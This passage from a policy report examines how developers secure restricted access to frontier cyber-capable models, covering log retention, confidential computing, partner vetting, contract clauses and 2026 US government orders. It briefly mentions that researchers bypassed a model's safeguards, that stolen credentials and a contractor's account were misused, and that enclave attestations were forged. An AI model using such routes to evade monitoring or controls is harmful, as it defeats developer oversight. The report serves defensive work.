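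Some partners also dislike having a supplier watch their work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that security specialists in the programme accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. Nobody has published how many organisations refused these terms, but Anthropic has worked on an alternative with more than 100 customers.

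Developers also have a strong reason to keep logs. Anthropic found its models' intrusions into outside companies by searching old records, in one case about seven months after the event. A developer that deletes its logs immediately can still block an obviously harmful request as it arrives, but it can't later find out what else an intruder did.

Storing logs for less time reduces how much a thief can copy, but it can also delete the record of early misuse. A 30-day log holds about a third as much as a 90-day log. If a stolen key goes unnoticed for 59 days, as one of xAI's exposed keys could have, a 30-day log no longer covers the first 29 days.

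Anthropic's proposed answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on 1 September 2026. The system stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes it as combining zero data retention at Anthropic with automated monitoring for misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. Meanwhile, eligible customers can use some models with no retention, and a credential stolen from such a customer may be harder to trace.

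This would remove the central store but give customers more responsibility. An intruder who took over a customer's cloud account might delete the evidence, as might a customer who was misusing the model. Storage that nobody can alter before a set date would help in both cases.

For most partners, the developer could sensibly record the account, time, model and network address of each request, while the partner keeps the text. The developer could then spot a stolen credential without holding a list of the partner's security flaws. Investigators would still need the partner's cooperation to learn what a thief had asked.

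### Confidential computing for deeper access

Some outside testers may want to study a model's internal calculations or fine-tune it, which they cannot do with access to its answers alone. An ordinary computer set up for that work could let them copy the weights. Confidential computing can let them run experiments on the weights without being able to read them.

The experiment runs in a secure enclave within a machine. The hardware isolates the enclave and encrypts its memory, so even the machine's administrator normally can't look inside. Before any secret data goes in, the hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software, a step called attestation. The developer's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the fingerprint matches the version both sides have approved. The tester can also encrypt the questions it sends in, so the developer can't read them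 and train the model to pass.

An enclave protects against administrators and intruders on the host machine, but it will still run a bad program. If the approved software can return anything, a tester could use it to extract the weights a piece at a time. The remedy is to limit the software's output. At one megabyte a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 2,700 years. This makes testing less flexible, because each change to the experiment needs new approval.

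Cloud hosts already rent out Nvidia chips with confidential computing, and Meta has used the technology to process WhatsApp messages with AI without being able to read them. Researchers at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, found in 2024 that it slowed typical language-model requests on one Nvidia chip by less than 7%.

Its use for testing secret models is much less mature. The nonprofit OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but used a small public model instead of a secret one. In 2025 Anthropic and Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, published a design for running large models this way, which Anthropic presented as early research.

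Physical attacks are the most serious known weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD's protections. With those keys they could forge attestations, including ones that Nvidia's system relied on. The attack requires hands-on access to the machine, and Intel and AMD do not promise to stop such attacks. It therefore makes more sense for a developer to keep the enclave in a guarded data centre and let the tester send the experiment there than to send its weights to an enclave on the tester's premises.

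## Vetting, contracts and government oversight

A developer can block requests on its own servers, but it can't use them to check whether a partner has done background checks on its employees or will report a stolen laptop. Developers try to address these risks by vetting organisations before admitting them and by writing duties into contracts. In 2026 the US government also began to influence who gets access.

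### What vetting can establish

Developers vet applicants before granting them access to a model. Vetting can show who an applicant is, what they want the model for and how they protect their systems. The evidence is usually good for identity, weaker for purpose and weakest for security.

Company registers and photo ID are usually enough to confirm identity, but ownership and outside influence can be harder to trace. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials worried that some partners with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China, reportedly referring to a South Korean telecoms company. Checking that company's name and address would not have revealed any such links. The industry group BSA proposes asking who owns, controls or materially influences each applicant, and whether the applicant has ties to a "country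 of concern".

To judge an applicant's purpose, a developer can ask for a project description and evidence that the team already does this kind of work. However, an applicant can lie about the project, or describe it truthfully and later find other uses for the model.

Evidence about security goes out of date. Suppose a developer approves a bank in January, based on a manager's answers to questions about the bank's security. The bank changes its login supplier in March and hires contract programmers in May, and the manager leaves in June. The answers were true in January, but by summer they no longer describe the bank accurately.

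Vetting can't show what an approved person will do with a login. The contract worker in the Mythos Preview case reportedly had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models, so a check of the worker's identity and employer would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Questionnaires, certificates, audits and continuous checks

| Method | Source of the evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
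| Questionnaire | The applicant's own answers | Which controls the applicant says it has | Nobody checks the answers |
| Certificate | A firm that assesses the applicant against a general standard | That the applicant manages security in an organised way | It may not cover the systems that use the model |
| Audit | An outsider who inspects systems and records | Whether particular controls worked in the period examined | It is expensive, and things change before the next one |
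| Continuous check | Software that tests settings or activity | Whether a control is working now | It covers only what software can observe |

A questionnaire takes little effort to administer, and a false answer gives the developer grounds to end the contract. But the person who fills it in may not know how programmers store their keys.

The best-known security certificate, ISO 27001, normally lasts three years, with a shorter assessment each year. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a bank could hold a valid one for its payments centre that doesn't cover the programmers who use the restricted model. General standards also don't test whether someone approved for one AI model can reach another.

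An audit can check who still has access. The auditor can ask for a list of everyone with access, compare it with personnel records and try a login that should have stopped working. The audit covers only the agreed scope, so an auditor who examines a partner's own systems may never look at its subcontractor's.

How often a developer checks a control matters as much as how well. If a control can fail at any time and the developer checks it at fixed intervals, the next check comes on average half an interval after the failure. That is six months for a yearly audit and 12 hours for a daily automatic test, so the automatic test can prevent more harm than the audit even if it is much cruder.

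Continuous checks make sense for anything the developer's servers can observe. For everything else, such as how the partner trains staff and stores findings, the developer must either trust the partner's account or send someone to inspect.

### The clauses that matter

A contract can give the developer a right to information and a right to end access, although it can't block a request. It also gives a partner's managers a reason to spend money on security.

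A named-user clause restricts access to people on an agreed list. The server can then check each login against the list, and a shared team account breaches the contract even if nobody misuses it. The clause needs a deadline for removing people who leave, because otherwise the partner can comply with an outdated list.

Limits on subcontracting restrict which other companies may handle credentials, prompts or findings. A practical limit requires the partner to name these companies and get the developer's consent before adding another. A complete ban is unrealistic for a bank that relies on contract programmers and outside cloud services.

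The partner should then impose matching duties on its own suppliers, which lawyers call flow-down. EU data protection law already requires this. A company that processes personal data for another needs written authorisation to bring in a subcontractor, must bind the subcontractor to the same duties, and remains liable if the subcontractor fails.

Flow-down generally cannot bind the people who maintain free software, because they sign no contract with the companies that use it. The attackers who breached Mercor got in through one such component, LiteLLM, and no clause in a developer's agreement with Mercor could have bound LiteLLM's maintainers. The company that chooses such a component has to take responsibility for checking it.

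Reporting deadlines add up along a supply chain. US defence contractors have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. Suppose the same limit applies at each step of a managed access programme, and a breach occurs at a cloud host used by a partner's subcontractor. The host, the subcontractor and the partner each have 72 hours to tell the next company in the chain, so the developer might not hear for nine days even if everyone meets the deadline. To hear within three days, the developer would have to give each company 24 hours or require the host to notify it directly. Even then, the time limit runs from when somebody discovers the breach, which may be long after the intruder got in.

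An audit right lets the developer, or an independent firm, inspect how a partner handles access. If one inspection takes ten working days, inspecting 200 partners once a year takes 2,000 days of work, or about nine full-time auditors. If each partner also has five relevant suppliers to inspect, the total rises to about 55 auditors. A developer could instead inspect only the riskiest partners and a random sample of the others. Banks and power companies may not want an AI company looking through their systems, and for them an independent auditor who reports only the conclusions is a reasonable compromise.

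With an end date, access stops unless somebody renews it, so it doesn't continue just because nobody remembered to cancel it.

A deletion clause is harder to write. A bank that leaves a programme still needs the list of flaws in its own code to fix them. It has less reason to keep old credentials, working attack code or details of flaws in other companies' software. The clause should also cover backups and subcontractors' copies, but the developer will usually have to accept the bank's word that these have been deleted.

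### RUSI's division of duties

Hurel and colleagues list security controls for seven of the risks they identify and mark who is responsible for each group of controls. They wrote the list for outside testers, but the four risks below apply equally to partners.

| Risk | Technical controls (developer) | Procedures (shared) | Contract terms (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, environments that block exports | Staff screening, review of session logs | Destruction of data |
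| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving | Training, plans for unexpected discoveries | Notice of incidents, joint security standards |
| Credential compromise | Multi-factor login, hardware keys, least privilege | Training, monitoring for unusual activity | Notice of breaches, a security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular access reviews, checklists for leavers | End dates, termination procedures, a search for dormant accounts |

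Across the full list, the developer alone is responsible for all seven groups of technical controls and one group of procedures. It shares responsibility for the other 13 groups with the tester.

It makes sense for the developer to do the technical work, since it runs the servers and can apply one rule to everybody. The shared duties need more detail before they can go into a contract. When a tester's employee leaves, for example, only the tester knows about it promptly, and only the developer can cancel access to the model. If the contract makes this a joint duty, each can wait for the other to act. A better contract would require the tester to report the departure the same day and the developer to cancel access within an hour of the report. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar problem with the test environments that were open to the internet, because neither company made sure they were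 closed.

The list doesn't include a right to audit testers after they have received access, or a duty for testers to bind their own suppliers. Hurel and colleagues do recommend regularly verifying access, which would catch some of the same problems but wouldn't reveal that a tester had passed its work to a company the developer had never heard of.

### Which terms are public

OpenAI's published terms for its cyber programme cover credential sharing and who may use the model, but are unclear about contract staff. They require customers to report suspected misuse immediately, which is stricter than a 72-hour deadline but depends on customers noticing the misuse.

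Anthropic has published its rules on users and what applicants must attest to, but the original Glasswing members are still on their earlier terms for the models they already use.

It is unclear whether either company can inspect a partner's systems, what a partner must delete when it leaves, and how far its duties extend to subcontractors. Large customers often negotiate such terms privately, so their contracts may well include them. The agreements with deployment contractors matter at least as much, and outsiders know even less about them. Anthropic has described the new conditions for its outside cyber testers, but not the terms that governed the contract worker's access in the Mythos case.

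A developer could publish its standard clauses without revealing anything useful to an attacker. For example, a 24-hour reporting deadline works just as well when it is public, and a small supplier could prepare for it before applying.

### Proposals for common rules

Each developer currently sets its own conditions and chooses its own partners. "Responsible Advanced Access", a proposal published by the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, would replace this system with public rules. Its writers all work for the US telecoms company Comcast, which might itself qualify for early access.

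The proposal is modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting flaws privately before publishing them. Before this practice existed, some researchers published flaws immediately, some companies denied them, and users suffered. Shared rules gave researchers legal protection and companies time to respond. The Comcast authors believe that private decisions about AI access will cause similar problems. A developer can't know all the technology that different industries use, so it will overlook some important defenders, and those it leaves out may suspect favouritism.

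One proposal is a public framework that would set out who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets the rules and penalties. Participants' duties would include handling the model securely and sharing lessons promptly. Under this proposal, the framework could use existing forums, such as the US government's telecommunications security advisory committee, and would not need a licensing system.

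The comparison with vulnerability disclosure is a better argument for open rules than for any particular security measure. A researcher who reports a flaw passes on one piece of information, which loses most of its value to attackers once users install the patch. A partner's access to a model continues for months, and an attacker could steal it at any point. The proposal calls for monitoring and consistent enforcement but does not specify who would inspect a participant's systems.

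BSA proposes a voluntary partnership between government and industry that would decide which AI systems need a phased release and which organisations get them first. The partnership would judge applicants by their trustworthiness, their ability to use the system and the likely benefit to others. It would also explain its refusals and say how long each restricted phase should last.

BSA's framework is fairly complete for choosing partners but has little on supervising them. One of its 13 questions for applicants is whether the organisation can limit unintended access, and two others cover recognised security standards and certificates. None covers the applicant's subcontractors, and the framework has no schedule for checking the answers again.

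A common set of rules would still help security by reducing duplicate work. A contractor that works for four developers may now have to answer four questionnaires and follow four sets of instructions. With one agreed standard, it could spend more of its time meeting the requirements, and the developers could share the cost of an audit, although a weakness in the standard would affect all four.

### The objection from small defenders

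Strict requirements favour large organisations. One of BSA's questions is whether an applicant has "the scale, resources, governance, and operational maturity" to use the system well. A rural hospital with two IT workers would struggle to say yes. A security certificate can cost a small organisation tens of thousands of dollars, including preparation. The organisation may also have nobody free to answer a long questionnaire.

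One response is to reduce the cost. BSA wants its partnership to look for ways to remove financial barriers, and the Comcast paper notes that governments have sometimes paid to fix software flaws on a large scale. Another is to rely on a security firm's service, which helps the hospital find flaws but leaves it dependent on the firm's prices and priorities.

The objection is also much stronger against some requirements than others. Two hardware keys per person cost little, and a hospital with three named users can review its access list in a minute, which a multinational bank can't. Requirements about size and paperwork exclude small defenders and show little about how they would handle a login. Dropping the login requirements as well would be a mistake, because an attacker who steals the hospital's access can use it against anyone, and the hospital can't accept that risk on other people's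 behalf.

### The executive order and the export controls

The US government's approach in 2026 was voluntary at first. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

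The order provides for cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements when the government itself receives a model. It has no equivalent provision for the trusted partners.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on 9 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

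The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its later tests support its position. Every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

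The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched both models off for everyone. With a current list of named users and their nationalities, Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5 running for some partners. Such a list would not have worked for Fable 5, which had a vast public user base.

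Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview because the order named only the two newer models. They included the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Constantin concludes that the outcome followed the export rule and not merit. Security doesn't explain the outcome either, since the order didn't cover the model that the Discord group had reportedly used.

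On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the ban. Semafor reports that more than 100 US institutions could receive Mythos 5. The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Under that wording, a foreign worker at a testing contractor would apparently still have needed a licence unless the contractor was listed.

Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. He may have meant the partners' security, Anthropic's controls on the model or both. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases and had agreed to detect and address security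 risks, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about misuse.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought existing law didn't cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

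If the government's interpretation stands, giving a partner's foreign employee a login could count as an export. Companies with controlled technology already manage this problem through technology control plans, which set out who may use the technology and under what conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in such a plan, among other things. Requiring every Mythos partner to have one would have addressed how partners handle access, but the reported wording of the June letters contains no such requirement.

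OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Semafor and Bloomberg described the partners as approved by the government. The difference matters because a government that approves a list takes on some responsibility for who is on it.

### Gold Eagle

The executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of War and private companies. The clearinghouse takes in reports of flaws, checks and ranks them, and coordinates repairs. It is also meant to reduce duplicate scanning, which would help maintainers who now receive the same finding from several organisations.

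The Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles the flaws that partners find and has no role in deciding whether they can use a model. It could shorten the time that a list of unpatched flaws remains dangerous, especially if it gets the most serious ones to people who can fix them. It could also become a very attractive target, because it combines findings from many companies and industries. The White House's launch announcement doesn't explain who may read unpatched findings or how the clearinghouse protects them.

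The risk depends on how much detail Gold Eagle keeps. If it keeps full technical details of 10,000 unpatched flaws, one intruder could take them all. It could instead keep a short description and a fingerprint of each flaw, which would still let it spot many duplicates, and leave the details with the finder and the maintainer. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes other federal, state and private schemes with the same purpose. A partner that reports one flaw to three of them creates three more copies to protect.

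### The September accord and outside auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

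The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Standards for internal controls and reviews by boards are due the following January (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), after the auditors are hired. This need not be a problem if the auditors spend their first weeks learning how each company works, but an early report that everything is in order would mean little without agreed standards to test against.

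Developers publish security policies that outsiders can seldom check. Outside audits could correct this, but only if auditors are free to report bad news. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, so an auditor who hopes to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the scope and main conclusions of each audit would help, as would requiring developers to explain any change of auditor.

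### Access decisions and security tests

| Measure | What it decides or examines | Does it test partners' or contractors' security? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Which models are covered, and help in choosing partners | It sets no such test |
| Export order, 12 June | Whether foreign nationals may use two models | No |
| Partial exemption, 26 June | Which organisations may use Mythos 5 | Unclear |
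| Gold Eagle, July | Which flaws need repair first | No |
| Accord, 29 September | Developers' controls, audits and board oversight | Only if the auditors' scope includes it |

Most of these measures govern who gets access or what happens to the results. Choosing partners carefully adds some security because it can exclude a company under a hostile government's influence. But none of the published measures would clearly have stopped the Discord group. The contract worker's firm was already part of Anthropic's supply chain, and the reported weakness was in what the worker's account could access.

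The accord has the best chance of filling this gap, because an auditor inside a developer can see the accounts it has given to other companies. The accord's stated purpose of monitoring "model safety" could lead auditors to focus on how the models behave. Developers could avoid that by including contractors, suppliers and partners in the audit's scope before the auditors start.

Some of the tests would be simple. An auditor could pick people who recently left a contractor and check whether their credentials still work. If one in ten former staff still has access, a sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance. The auditor could also use a test account at a contractor to request a model that the account isn't authorised to use, and see whether the server refuses and whether anyone follows up.
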